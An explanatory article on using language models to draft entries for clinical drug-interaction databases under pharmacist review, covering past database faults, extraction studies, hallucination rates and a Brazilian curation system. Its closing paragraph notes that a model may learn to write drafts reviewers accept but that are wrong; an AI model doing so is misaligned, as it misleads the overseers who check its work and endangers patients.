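# Human review of language-model output before it enters clinical drug knowledge bases

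## Drug knowledge bases and how they are edited

A drug knowledge base is a structured collection of statements about medicines that clinicians and their prescribing software consult. Publishers, professional bodies and regulators maintain these databases, and pharmacists have traditionally written their content. Two systems described in 2026, PATOS-Lector-PRISMA in Brazil and SafeRx in Romania, instead use a language model to draft statements from source documents. People then check the drafts, though only some of them in SafeRx. Whether this checking is good enough depends partly on what happens to an error once it is in a knowledge base, and partly on how well people edited these databases before language models were used.

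### From an entry to an alert

Mianserin and citalopram are antidepressants that doctors in France should not prescribe together. The entry below follows the description in *Notification de sécurité* (2025), a safety notice from RESIP, which publishes the French database Base Claude Bernard.

- Drugs: mianserin and citalopram
- Effect: higher risk of ventricular arrhythmia, notably torsades de pointes, a fast heart rhythm that can kill
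- Severity tier: contraindicated
- Advice: do not combine
- Source: the French rule on combining drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm in this way

An assertion is a single checkable statement in an entry, for instance that methadone and citalopram are contraindicated together. Its provenance is the record of which document, version and passage it came from, and who handled it. The document is often the label, the official product information that a regulator approves. Extraction is turning the prose of such a document into fields. It takes more care than the finished entry suggests, because a single field may have to reflect a rule and its exceptions. According to OMEDIT Pays de la Loire (2020), a regional French medicines observatory, combining two drugs that can cause torsades de pointes is contraindicated. For some drugs that doctors can hardly do without, such as methadone, the combination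 is only "not recommended", unless the other drug is citalopram or one of a few others, in which case it is still contraindicated.

An interaction's severity tier determines how strongly software interrupts the clinician. The official list from the French medicines regulator ANSM, the *Thésaurus des interactions médicamenteuses* (2020), has four tiers, from most to least severe: "contraindicated", "not recommended", "precautions for use" and "take into consideration". The advice can also carry conditions. For example, the entry for abatacept (an immunosuppressant) with live vaccines reads "not recommended", and the warning continues for three months after treatment stops.

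Publishers supply the database as a module that developers build into the health-record software prescribers use, as U.S. Pharmacist describes. The software company then loads updates on its own schedule. Enterprise Health, for example, imports files from the publisher First DataBank every Saturday at 2 a.m., rebuilds its own databases from them, and has each client's server check for changes overnight, according to its *Drug Interaction/Allergy Warnings*. When a doctor enters citalopram for a patient who already takes mianserin, the software looks up the pair and shows a warning. Software that combines a knowledge base with patient data to warn or advise is called clinical decision support.

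Prescribers may not see the information in a database even when it is correct. Hospitals that use Medi-Span, a rival American database, can restrict which types of alert their staff see, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Learn About Medi-Span*. In June, Vidal (2025), another French publisher, reported that prescribing software had not displayed the message telling users that a drug was unknown to its database. Doctors saw no alerts for that drug and could not tell that the checks had not run.

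### Why a stored error is worse than a wrong reply

From October 2024 to April 2025, the alert for mianserin and citalopram did not appear in software that relied on Base Claude Bernard. RESIP listed nine programming interfaces and a mobile app as affected, and knew of one clinical case connected with the fault.

The gap in the database applied to every patient on both drugs, in every practice that used the product, whether or not anyone thought to check the combination. The product also had the authority of medical software designed to flag such pairs, so a doctor would take the absence of a warning to mean that the two drugs were safe together. A chatbot that wrongly tells one doctor the same thing may be just as dangerous, and it may well repeat the error, but it answers only when someone asks, and its next answer may differ. This kind of combination was not unusual. ANSM (2022), a letter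 to health professionals about citalopram and the closely related escitalopram, cited a study of French hospitals that found a high number of prescriptions pairing them with drugs that are contraindicated for the same cardiac reason.

One advantage of storage is that a correction reaches users through the same channels as the error. RESIP fixed the fault in its May 2025 update. Users connected through web services got the fix automatically, while those with a local copy had to download it. The update could not help patients who had already received both drugs, so RESIP asked everyone who had prescribed or dispensed them on one prescription during those months to contact the patients again.

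### How pharmacists write and check entries

Elsevier's *What are Clinical Pharmacology's editorial policies?* (2025) describes the traditional method at one large reference work. Each member of the editorial staff monitors certain therapeutic categories for approvals, label changes, trials, practice guidelines and warnings from safety organisations. A licensed pharmacist with practice experience writes the new text, and a managing editor, also a licensed pharmacist, checks the facts before the text goes into the product. There are no quarterly deadlines, so an urgent label change can be handled before other updates. Because manufacturers have an interest in the wording, Elsevier routes all contact with them through a single point of contact, staffed by people who do not produce the drug monographs.

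This procedure is sensible and, as described, looks much like the review of a model's draft, except that a pharmacist writes the draft. It is the obvious baseline for any new method, but Elsevier's policy gives no figure for the managing editors' catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that they stop, or for how many mistakes they miss.

Besides checking facts, editors decide what deserves an entry. Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy*, from December 2023, gives unusually specific criteria for this decision. Micromedex, a leading American database, includes contraindicated pairs, and interactions where the source names the substance and either gives advice a clinician can act on or reports a clinically important effect. Published evidence also qualifies if it meets a minimum, such as a human study with at least six subjects, or a case report that scores as "probable" on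 a standard causality scale. Editors leave out interactions known only from test tubes or animals, effects that occur only outside normal doses, and effects without clinical relevance. The policy also cites an expert group's advice that a database need not follow the label where the label does not match the evidence. A system that drafts its entries from labels alone will therefore include warnings that an experienced editor would have dropped, even if its extraction is perfectly faithful.

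Editors drop warnings because clinicians override most of the ones they get. Merative cites a 2014 study in which physicians overrode drug-interaction alerts 95% of the time, and earlier estimates that range from 33% to 96%. An override is not necessarily a mistake, as the doctor may know about the interaction and have a plan for it. But someone who dismisses most alerts is likely to dismiss an important one at some point, and every marginal entry adds to that risk.

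### How far the databases disagree

Editors draw that line in different places, and their databases differ greatly as a result. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017) compared three American products, First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum, in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*. Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) compared the British National Formulary, the French Thésaurus and Micromedex in *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, using data collected between 2018 and 2020. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*.

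| Comparison | Interacting pairs found | In one database only | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | 8.6 million | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | 121,351 | 78% | 5.7% |
| Shareef and colleagues | 1,143 | 70% | 9.4% |

The shares are very similar, but the totals differ widely because the three teams counted different things. Fung and colleagues paired specific drug products across whole databases, Kontsioti and colleagues paired active ingredients across whole databases, and Shareef and colleagues counted only the pairs in their 130 prescriptions.

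Some of the gap arises because countries license different drugs, and a British reference has no reason to cover a medicine that isn't sold in Britain. Kontsioti and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 690 ingredients that appear in the interaction sections of all three sources. Of the remaining 44,719 pairs, 56% were still in only one source and 16% were in all three, so most of the disagreement persisted.

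The findings on severity are more mixed. Shareef and colleagues calculated kappa for the 107 pairs that all three databases listed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for what the clinician should do. The three databases agreed on the severity tier for 39 of the 107 pairs. Micromedex rated the combination of atorvastatin (a cholesterol drug) and the anticoagulant dabigatran "major, avoid", while the other two rated it "minor, no action". Much of the disagreement seems to arise because Micromedex is stricter overall. It rated 61% of the shared pairs "major", compared with 16% for Lexicomp and 22% for Drugs.com. The researchers also had to convert each product's terms to a common scale, and they warn that this could have affected the figures.

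Fung and colleagues report the most reassuring results of the three. They found more agreement than disagreement on severity, especially for contraindicated pairs. When they applied a US government list of highly significant interactions to a set of prescriptions, each of the three products covered at least 99.8% of the alerts it produced. The databases seem to agree on a core of dangerous combinations but differ on the many others. Clinicians notice those differences in the number of alerts they receive. On the same prescriptions, First DataBank would have raised 25 alerts per thousand, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145.

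Most of these disagreements are not errors, or at least not errors like the missing mianserin alert. In that case, the source was clear and the publisher agreed with it, but the software showed no alert. Two editors who read the same weak case report and disagree about whether to include it have both done their job.

Some differences between databases are hard to classify as either errors or differences of judgement. In 2019 the French Thésaurus put the combination of the painkiller tramadol and the antidepressant paroxetine in its lowest tier, while the British source rated it "severe" and Micromedex rated it "major". A year later the French regulator moved it up to "not recommended". The change could be seen as correcting a mistake or revising a judgement, and the databases do not show which. Anyone who scores a model or a human reviewer against a single database will therefore count some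 differences of judgement as errors.

A knowledge base can also store disagreements instead of resolving them. Pfundner, Schönberg and colleagues (2015), in *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content*, loaded 1,150 interactions into Wikidata, the open database connected to Wikipedia. Each claim in Wikidata has its own source, and contradictory claims can be stored together. However, prescribing software still needs a single tier to determine whether to interrupt the prescriber.

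### Errors that reached clinical software

RESIP's notice gives no cause for the missing mianserin alert. Vidal has disclosed more about its own faults, most of which did not come from errors in the facts about the drugs.

The clearest case is from autumn 2020, when a change in Vidal's internal production procedures altered the order in which its database delivered dose units (*Fiche d'avertissement*, 2020). The units were all valid, but milligrams now tended to come first instead of tablets or capsules. Some prescribing software showed the units in the order received, so doctors used to accepting the default could write "1 mg" when they meant "1 tablet". For a 0.2 mg tablet, that is five times the intended dose. Three monthly versions went out with the changed order from September onwards, and in mid-November Vidal announced that it would restore the old order in the next one.

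In March 2025, Vidal (2025) reported a fault in Sentinel, a product that flags risky situations to pharmacists. The system attached properties to drugs incorrectly and at random, so rules that depended on those properties did not fire. Vidal knew of no reports from the field. Correcting the fault required new versions of both the database and the software.

Patients normally take oral methotrexate no more than once a week, and a daily tablet is an overdose. Vidal (2026) reported that its checking service had returned no alert for a prescription of one tablet a day. The prescribing software had sent only the total dose per 24 hours, without the dose per intake or the interval between doses. Vidal had added a methotrexate safeguard in November 2025, but its notice also points to a February 2026 change to the algorithm that was meant to reduce irrelevant alerts.

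A second pharmacist reading entries one by one would probably have caught none of these faults, which lay in how the system ordered, linked or filtered the data after the editors had finished with it. The safety notices establish that errors in human-edited databases reach patients' prescriptions. They do not show how common such errors are, or how often editors misread their sources, because they record only the failures that somebody noticed. A dose limit that a pharmacist copied wrongly and nobody questioned would not be among them.

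### Where a language model can enter the work

Extraction is the most natural place to use a language model. *La mue numérique des bases de données médicamenteuses*, in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, reported that French publishers were already using machine learning to help pharmacists enter information faster, and that both Vidal and Claude Bernard were working on generative AI. A language model goes further and writes the candidate entry, an assertion that nobody has accepted yet. Under a curation gate, the candidate becomes reference material only after a documented decision by a reviewer, usually a pharmacist, to accept it. The reviewer has to find the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

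Such mistakes are easy to make with drug labels. Pfundner and colleagues discuss the sleeping drug ramelteon, which patients should not take with the antidepressant fluvoxamine because, according to the label, the combination raises ramelteon levels 190-fold. This interaction is easy to extract because both drugs are named. But the Wikipedia article on ramelteon also advises caution with other drugs that inhibit the same liver enzyme, in wording that seems to come from the label. Turning that advice into entries requires knowing which drugs those are. The researchers name eleven, including the common antibiotic ciprofloxacin, none of which the article mentioned. A model that fills in such a list is adding information from outside the passage, so the reviewer can't check it by rereading the passage.

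A model can also grade severity. Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues, in *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes* (2025), gave ChatGPT and Gemini 19 serious interactions along with their ratings in Micromedex and WebMD. The two databases differed on 12 of them, and both models chose the stricter rating every time. This is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because the prompt had told them to prefer the stricter rating when in doubt. A more informative result is that ChatGPT moved methylene blue with cyproheptadine down one tier, although both databases had given the pair their highest rating. A reviewer who looked only at the cases where the databases conflicted would have missed this downgrade.

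The last possibility is to let the model answer the clinician's question directly. Vidal told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien that it was working on its search engine to do something similar for patients, and commercial products for clinicians now exist. The model generates each answer when the question is asked, so the answer never passes through a curation gate, and the person who asked is the first to read it. Pharmacists can vet the material the model draws on beforehand and audit a sample of answers afterwards.

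## Errors language models make when drafting entries

A model's draft can be wrong in at least five ways. Models actually made the OxyNorm and methylene blue mistakes below, and the other three examples are illustrations.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | The antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. A draft puts the same warning on the diabetes drug metformin, whose label has no such warning. |
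| Misread passage | A draft ends the French warning on abatacept and live vaccines at the last dose instead of three months later. |
| Wrong drug identity | The leaflet for the painkiller OxyNorm lists iron oxide as an inactive ingredient. The draft lists iron. |
| Wrong severity tier | ChatGPT put methylene blue with cyproheptadine one tier below the databases' rating. |
| Omission | A draft on ciprofloxacin leaves out myasthenia gravis. |

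A reviewer can find a misread passage or a swapped ingredient by comparing the draft with the source. Reviewers can often spot a misspelled drug name, a problem in SafeRx, without checking the source. An invented fact takes longer to confirm because the reviewer has to check that it appears nowhere in the document. It may also be true, like the ramelteon interactions that a model could add from outside the label.

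Severity is harder to check because many labels give no tier, so the model has to choose one. *DART* (2025) describes a system in which a model first summarises the parts of each Italian drug label that bear on interactions. The system then grades each interaction as absent, minor, moderate or major. If the summary leaves out a drug, the system may well grade the pair as "absent", and that kind of severity error is really an omission. Omissions are the hardest of the five errors to handle at a curation gate, because the reviewer has no candidate entry to reject.

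### Drafting from a supplied document

Extraction studies usually report precision, the share of extracted assertions that are correct, and recall, the share of assertions in the source that the model extracted.

*MEDAKA* (Sengupta, Selby and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to turn about 13,000 leaflets from the Irish medicines regulator into a database. The model read each leaflet whole and returned nine kinds of fact, including side effects, contraindications, dosage, storage and tablet colour. It did this five times per leaflet, and the pipeline kept only facts that appeared in at least three outputs.

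The researchers then checked 3,549 extracted relations from 100 leaflets by hand, each linking a drug to one fact. They judged 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% wrong. They also searched ten leaflets for facts the model had missed and found 79 out of 619, a recall of 87.2%. On average, the model missed about eight facts per leaflet and extracted little more than one that was wrong or only partly correct.

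The voting step may have contributed to this imbalance, because it removes true facts that the model found only twice as well as inventions that appear in a single run. The 96.6% figure covers tablet colours and storage instructions along with contraindications and doses, and the study gives no separate error rate for the facts that could harm a patient if they were wrong.

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system that separates some of the harder material. It splits each document into sections and sends them to models with different instructions, such as one for dosing and another for interactions. Each model must return the exact source text with each fact, so a reviewer can see where it came from. To test the system, a senior clinical pharmacist extracted 3,874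 records by hand from 100 documents.

With all three models tested, overall precision was above 82% and recall above 84%. For GPT-4o, that works out at about seven wrong records per document and six missing ones. The results differed by type of fact:

| Model | Doses, limits and conditions: precision / recall | Interactions and other links: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% / 82% | 96% / 96% |
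| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% / 84% | 98% / 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% / 85% | 88% / 91% |

Dosing rules are probably harder for language models to draft than interactions because one rule can combine a number with conditions on age, weight and kidney function, and a mistake in any part makes the record wrong. An interaction may need only two drug names and a link between them.

These scores look much worse than MEDAKA's, but they aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. Sengupta and colleagues checked whether the leaflet supported each relation. Zhu and colleagues compared the output with one pharmacist's list, so a fact that the pharmacist overlooked or recorded differently could count against the model. The overall recall figures are also about a point lower than the separate ones imply, so small differences between the three models mean little.

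The way a system presents a document to the model strongly affects how many facts the model finds. GPT-4o's recall was 49% when it read whole documents without a template for the facts to collect. Recall rose to 77% with a template and one worked example, and to 85% with the section-by-section method. A publisher that buys a better model may still miss many facts if it gives the model whole labels and vague instructions.

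Accurately extracted entries can also lead to bad advice. Zhu and colleagues used their knowledge base to check the prescriptions of 100 hospital inpatients, and the system flagged saline as having no valid indication. Hospitals routinely use saline to dissolve drugs and flush lines, but package inserts do not list those as therapeutic uses, so a reviewer who compared the saline entry with the insert would have found no error. Such cases helped lower the precision of indication checks to 46%.

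Newer models have replaced all four models tested in these two studies. Current error rates may well be lower, though neither study can show by how much.

### A second model as judge

Checking 3,549 relations by hand is slow, so Sengupta and colleagues also gave the relations and the leaflets to another model, gpt-oss-120b. It marked each relation correct, partly correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. For example, it detected that OxyNorm contains iron oxide, not iron.

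| Verdict | Human check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,427 | 3,439 |
| Incorrect | 34 | 24 |
| Partly correct | 88 | 86 |

Sengupta and colleagues interpret the close match as strong agreement and suggest that a model judge could be an efficient alternative for checking at scale, with human evaluation as the reference standard. People flagged 122 relations as wrong or incomplete and the judge flagged 110, but these totals do not support that much confidence because they do not show whether both flagged the same relations. Even with no overlap, people and the judge would have agreed on over 93% of the relations because nearly all were correct. The study does not report the share of the 122 relations that the judge also flagged, which would be a more useful measure.

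The judge also received only the relations the first model had extracted, and its task was to grade them. It did not check for missing facts, which were the more common problem.

### Drafting from memory

A model without a document has to rely on what it retained from training. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B, all now old models. The models only had to identify interactions, so the study did not cover drafting entries or reviewing them before they enter a knowledge base. It used 750 scenarios written for the study, with correct answers from the commercial reference LexiDrug, and three clinical pharmacists reviewed each case.

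In 250 of the scenarios, the researchers gave each model two drugs and a proposed severity category, such as "monitor therapy" or "avoid combination", and asked whether the category was right. Half of the proposed categories were wrong, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The models scored between 50% and 61%. The researchers asked each question nine times, and the models were right all nine times in only 31% to 43% of cases.

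The models did better when asked which drugs interact. They correctly chose which of two drugs interacts with a third 82% to 87% of the time, and found the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs 69% to 80% of the time. Part of that improvement comes from the format, since every list contained an interaction and the models never had to conclude that there was none. Still, the results suggest that these models identify interactions more reliably than they rate their severity. Some of the severity "errors" may also be differences of judgement, because the commercial databases often disagree about tiers.

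The models missed some dangerous combinations. In the longer lists, they missed 20% to 26% of the "avoid" pairs based on the accuracy figures, though the paper's discussion gives 24% to 30%. The missed interactions included enoxaparin with alteplase, which raises the risk of bleeding, and phenytoin with apixaban, an anticoagulant that phenytoin makes less effective.

Giving the model a document helps considerably. Zhu and colleagues tested how well a model could find mistakes in more than 1,000 synthetic prescriptions. Working from memory, it reached 39% precision and 52% recall. Precision rose to 58% and recall to 76% when it had the whole package insert, and to 79% and 95% when it had selected facts from the knowledge base and a step-by-step checking procedure. The test favours documents, though, because another model wrote the mistakes specifically to contradict the inserts.

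Stronger models recall more drug facts from training. In *DrugRAG* (2025), ten models answered 141 questions in the style of a pharmacy licensing exam without outside help, and scores ranged from 46% to 92%, with GPT-5 highest. Adding drug information to the prompt raised the scores of the five models tested that way by 7 to 21 points. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 46% to 67%, still far below GPT-5's unaided score. But exam questions cover settled knowledge, and even a strong model cannot recall a label change that a regulator approved after its training.

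### Why models remember uses better than risks

In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (November 2026) examined whether some of these gaps come from the text that models learn from. For each of 574 drugs in PrimeKG, a public database of medical facts, they selected three conditions that the drug treats and three that rule out its use. They then searched for the names of those conditions in each drug's Wikipedia article, in 40 research abstracts from PubMed and, for the 472 drugs that had one, in the US label.

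| Text | Uses named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Whole US label | 23.7% | 22.9% |

General prose mentions a drug's uses about twice as often as its contraindications, while drug labels mention both almost equally often. The study compared uses with contraindications within each drug, so the longer articles about famous drugs do not explain the gap. The odds of finding a use in Wikipedia or PubMed were 2.19 times the odds of finding a contraindication. All the percentages are low partly because PrimeKG often records a narrow subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where a text gives only the general name.

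The models tested answered questions about drugs' uses more accurately than questions about contraindications. Five versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, were tested on multiple-choice questions with five options. Accuracy on uses rose from 32% in the smallest model to 50% in the largest. Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size, while random guessing would give 20%. OLMo-2 and Granite-3.1 also did much better on uses than on contraindications in a harder version of the test.

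When the researchers supplied a passage that named the condition, accuracy rose by 14 points on contraindications and 11 points on uses. Apparently, the models could interpret safety warnings as well as other text but had trouble recalling them.

Scarce text is a plausible cause, but Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation, as they did not trace the facts in the models' training data. It also can't be the whole explanation, because even among facts that Wikipedia names, the largest Qwen model got 84% of uses right but only 40% of contraindications. The researchers suggest that articles put uses at the top and warnings deep in long lists. The models tested were also small and from an older generation, and a flat trend up to 14 billion parameters may not continue in the far larger models companies now sell.

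Only 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications appeared in the "Contraindications" section of drug labels. Most of the others that the labels covered were in the boxed warning, the precautions and the section on specific populations, so a system that extracts from the "Contraindications" section alone will omit most of them.

A model that reads the whole label also risks misclassifying severity. Human annotators found that over 80% of the sentences matched to a contraindication were warnings or precautions, and about a tenth were outright prohibitions. A model that files them all as "contraindicated" will identify the right conditions but give many of them the wrong severity tier. When a passage named only a family of diseases, the models often chose a related disease instead of the correct one. A reviewer could easily miss that error because the passage seems to support the draft.

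### How often current models guess

None of the studies above tested the leading models of late 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a general knowledge test, provides the closest current evidence on invented facts. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, and measures both what models know and whether they recognise what they don't. The researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

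Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that a model gives a wrong answer in half the cases where it fails to give the right one, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

The rate varies widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both had a rate of 4%. The rate can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

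A low rate does not by itself make a model a good drafter, since a model can achieve one by refusing most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. If two models both knew 79% of the answers, one with a rate of 59% would give wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 21%, or about 12% of all questions. One with a rate of 4% would be wrong on less than 1% of all questions.

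Whether a model declines or guesses matters most when the template has a field that the label does not fill, such as a maximum dose for children. If the model declines, the pharmacist sees a blank, but a guess looks like any other entry. These rates may not carry over to extraction, because a model that has the document in front of it may behave differently. The small models that Rayeed and colleagues tested became more cautious when the supplied passage lacked the answer, choosing "not enough information" 26 points more often for uses and 33 points more often for contraindications.

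## From source document to accepted entry

PATOS-Lector-PRISMA, which the Porto Alegre start-up Pharmdata is developing, turns official Brazilian drug documents into entries that a person has accepted. Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026), all five of whom work with the company, describe the system in *PRISMA*. PATOS stores the documents. Lector uses a language model to draft entries from them and records the reviewer's decisions, so the curation gate is in Lector. PRISMA shows the accepted entries to health professionals. When the paper appeared in February 2026, PATOS held more than 17,000 documents, Lector was still in development and PRISMA was a prototype.

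The paper follows dipyrone, a drug for pain and fever that Brazilians buy without a prescription, through the system. The United States, Britain and France have banned it because it can cause agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A knowledge base imported from one of those countries might list dipyrone as prohibited, so a Brazilian system has good reason to start from Brazilian documents.

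### Keeping the source document

PATOS holds 192 documents on dipyrone. Twelve are labels from the Brazilian regulator Anvisa, twelve are hospital monographs, and the other 168 come from public databases. PATOS has five versions of the label for the brand Novalgina, dated from February 2024 to January 2026. Each version consists of a leaflet for patients and an insert for professionals.

PATOS gives each new file an identifier and records its source, type, capture date and whether it is the current version. It never changes the original file, and does any cleaning or sectioning in later stages. When a new version arrives, PATOS keeps the old one in the archive and marks it as no longer current. If it overwrote old versions, a reviewer who went back to check an entry might find a different text from the one the model was given.

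The system also computes a checksum, a string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even a comma changes the string, so anyone can recompute the checksum later to confirm that the file is the same. A match doesn't show that Pharmdata saved the right document or that the model read it correctly.

### Dividing the label into sections

Labels can be long, such as an older professional insert for Novalgina that runs to 11 pages. Lector uses a language model to split each document into a tree of sections and write a short summary of each section, so people can find a passage without reading the whole label. It currently uses Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, but Pharmdata can replace the model without changing the rest of the system.

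The summaries are a weak point because, in the process Neves and colleagues describe, a human decides on the finished entries but not on the summaries. If the summary of a label's contraindications omits one, a model that relies on the summaries may treat it as absent from the label. The Italian system DART has a similar weakness.

The dipyrone example also suggests an error at this stage. Neves and colleagues present the tree as a breakdown of the professional insert, but its headings are questions such as "When should I not use this medication?" These are patient leaflet headings, and they appear in Opella's *NOVALGINA*, the leaflet that Anvisa approved in January 2025 under the same registration number. Professional inserts have headings like "Contraindications", as in Opella's *ANADOR*, which covers another brand of dipyrone from the same manufacturer. Perhaps the model read the patient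 leaflet and the system recorded the wrong file, or perhaps the researchers mixed up the two documents when they wrote the paper. In either case, anyone who relies on the published record to check the entry will look in the wrong document.

### The Evidence Pack

Lector's candidate entry is called an Evidence Pack. The first one in the paper, EP-001, covers what dipyrone is for:

| Part | EP-001 |
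|---|---|
| Question | What is this medication indicated for? |
| Answer | Pain and fever in adults (500 mg tablet) |
| Conditions | Mild to moderate pain; not for people with hypersensitivity to dipyrone |
| Source | Professional insert of 16 January 2026, node 1.1 of the section tree |
| Limits | Does not cover off-label uses; depends on the patient, so consult a professional |
| Status | Accepted, with the reviewer's identity and the date |

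Each pack also has a type, such as indication, contraindication, warning, dosing or interaction. The type matters because a contraindication means the doctor should not use the drug, while a warning means the doctor may still decide to use it.

The source field in EP-001 identifies only a section of the insert, whereas PharmGraph-Auditor provides the exact words. A reviewer of EP-001 has to find those words in the section, which is easy for an indication but harder for a page of dosing rules.

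Even this simple pack may contain a mistake. The January 2025 leaflet recommends Novalgina for pain and fever in anyone over 15, not just adults, and doesn't limit it to mild or moderate pain. Unless the January 2026 insert is worded differently, the pack contains a condition that is not in its source. A reviewer could easily accept that condition because it sounds like something a label would include.

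### Accepting, rejecting or returning a pack

The reviewer can accept a pack, reject it or return it for revision, and must give a reason. Lector stores the decision in a separate record. Accepted packs link to a catalogue of medicines, and PRISMA is meant to show them in different forms to regulatory staff, prescribers, dispensers and the people who administer drugs. Each user should see the source, version, section and status of each assertion. Neves and colleagues treat any shortcut, such as generating an answer directly from a label, as a violation of the architecture.

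When something goes wrong, an investigator could use these records to see who accepted an entry, when, and from which text, and then look for other entries with the same problem. SafeRx keeps an audit log for similar reasons.

However, the paper does not specify what a reviewer must do before accepting a pack. Someone who compared every word with the label and someone who glanced at the draft would both leave an "accepted" status, a name and a reason.

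In a second example, Neves and colleagues imagine a doctor prescribing dipyrone to a patient who takes the anticoagulant warfarin. The resulting alert comes with an Evidence Pack anchored to the fifth version of the Novalgina professional insert, and with a recorded decision that the interaction is moderate and calls for monitoring the patient's clotting. Nobody has tested this with working prescribing software, but they state that the scenario uses only real data from the system.

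The interactions section of the January 2025 Novalgina leaflet does not mention warfarin, and neither does the Anador insert. Opella's *NOVALGINA FLASH*, the leaflet for a product that combines dipyrone with caffeine, does list warfarin among the drugs whose action dipyrone increases. The fifth version of the Novalgina insert may have added warfarin. If it didn't, the model or the reviewer took the interaction from somewhere else, and a pharmacist who followed the link would find nothing to support it. The entry may give good advice but cite the wrong source, and a careful reviewer should return it until someone corrects the citation.

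### Recording what a label does not mention

People with G6PD deficiency have too little of an enzyme that protects red blood cells, so certain drugs can destroy those cells. According to Neves and colleagues, the Novalgina professional insert does not address whether these patients can take dipyrone. Lector therefore has a pack, EP-039, with the question "Is dipyrone safe for patients with G6PD deficiency?" and the type "normative silence", which means the source takes no position on a clinically relevant question.

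Most databases would contain no entry on the matter. A missing entry could mean that the label allows the use, that the label does not mention it, that the model overlooked a warning, or that nobody looked. Prescribing software shows no alert in any of these cases, and doctors may take that as reassurance.

A label may not mention a group of patients because nobody has studied the drug in them, so the omission is not evidence that the drug is safe for them. Neves and colleagues borrow an idea from legal logic, that a system of rules can have gaps where it neither permits nor prohibits an action. When a label has such a gap, the stored answer should be "the label does not address this", and the software should show those words instead of "safe" or a blank.

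Reporting what a drug label omits is a good idea, but it needs limits. Every label leaves out an enormous number of things, and reporting them all would overwhelm users with useless messages, so someone has to choose which omissions to record. The paper restricts the category to clinically relevant questions but offers no method for picking them.

The bigger problem is that the example appears to be wrong. The January 2025 Novalgina leaflet contraindicates the drug for patients with congenital G6PD deficiency because it could destroy their red blood cells. The Anador professional insert and the Novalgina Flash leaflet contain the same contraindication, as does Sanofi-Aventis' *NOVALGINA*, an older professional insert from the brand's previous owner. The January 2026 insert could have dropped it, but that would be surprising, and Neves and colleagues mention no such change. More likely, the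 system recorded the contraindication as an absence of information. A doctor who relied on EP-039 would believe that the label does not address a use that it rules out.

It is unclear whether a reviewer ever accepted this pack, because the paper reports 38 curated packs and this one is number 39. But the researchers chose it to illustrate their method, so they apparently didn't notice the problem either.

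The example also shows that an omission is much harder to verify than a statement. A reviewer can confirm that a label contains a warning by finding one passage, but confirming that it doesn't requires searching the whole document, including for other names of the same condition. Here a text search would have been enough, since all four documents contain the abbreviation "G6PD". A silence pack could reasonably be required to list the search terms used and the version searched.

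Still, the pack has an advantage over a blank because a reviewer can reject it. EP-039 contains a specific claim about a specific label, and anyone with that label can check it.

### Learning only from accepted entries

In Lector, the model may learn only from material that a person has already accepted, which prevents errors from reinforcing themselves. Suppose the system used EP-039 as an example for later drafts before anyone had checked it. According to the paper, 24 manufacturers sell dipyrone in 500 mg tablets. The model might then report that their labels do not mention G6PD deficiency either. A reviewer who doubted one of those drafts could see that the others agreed and accept it, mistaking copies of the same error for independent support.

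Loops like this can also arise without a language model. *An Evidential Knowledge Representation for Drug-mechanisms and its Application to Drug Safety* (Boyce, 2008) describes the Drug Interaction Knowledge Base, in which human curators enter evidence for and against statements about how the body processes drugs. The system checks for circular support as the curators enter evidence. For example, one study might show that an enzyme breaks down drug A, but only if drug B blocks that enzyme and no other. If the evidence about drug B in turn assumes that the enzyme breaks down drug A, neither study supports the other. Boyce treats such circularity as a sign of faulty reasoning by the curators.

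Lector's rule keeps unreviewed drafts out of the material the model learns from, but it cannot keep out errors that a reviewer has accepted. Those errors may do more harm because they have a pharmacist's approval. The model may also learn to write drafts that reviewers like but that are not always correct. If reviewers tend to accept plausible extra conditions, such as "mild to moderate pain", learning from those drafts will make the model more likely to add others.

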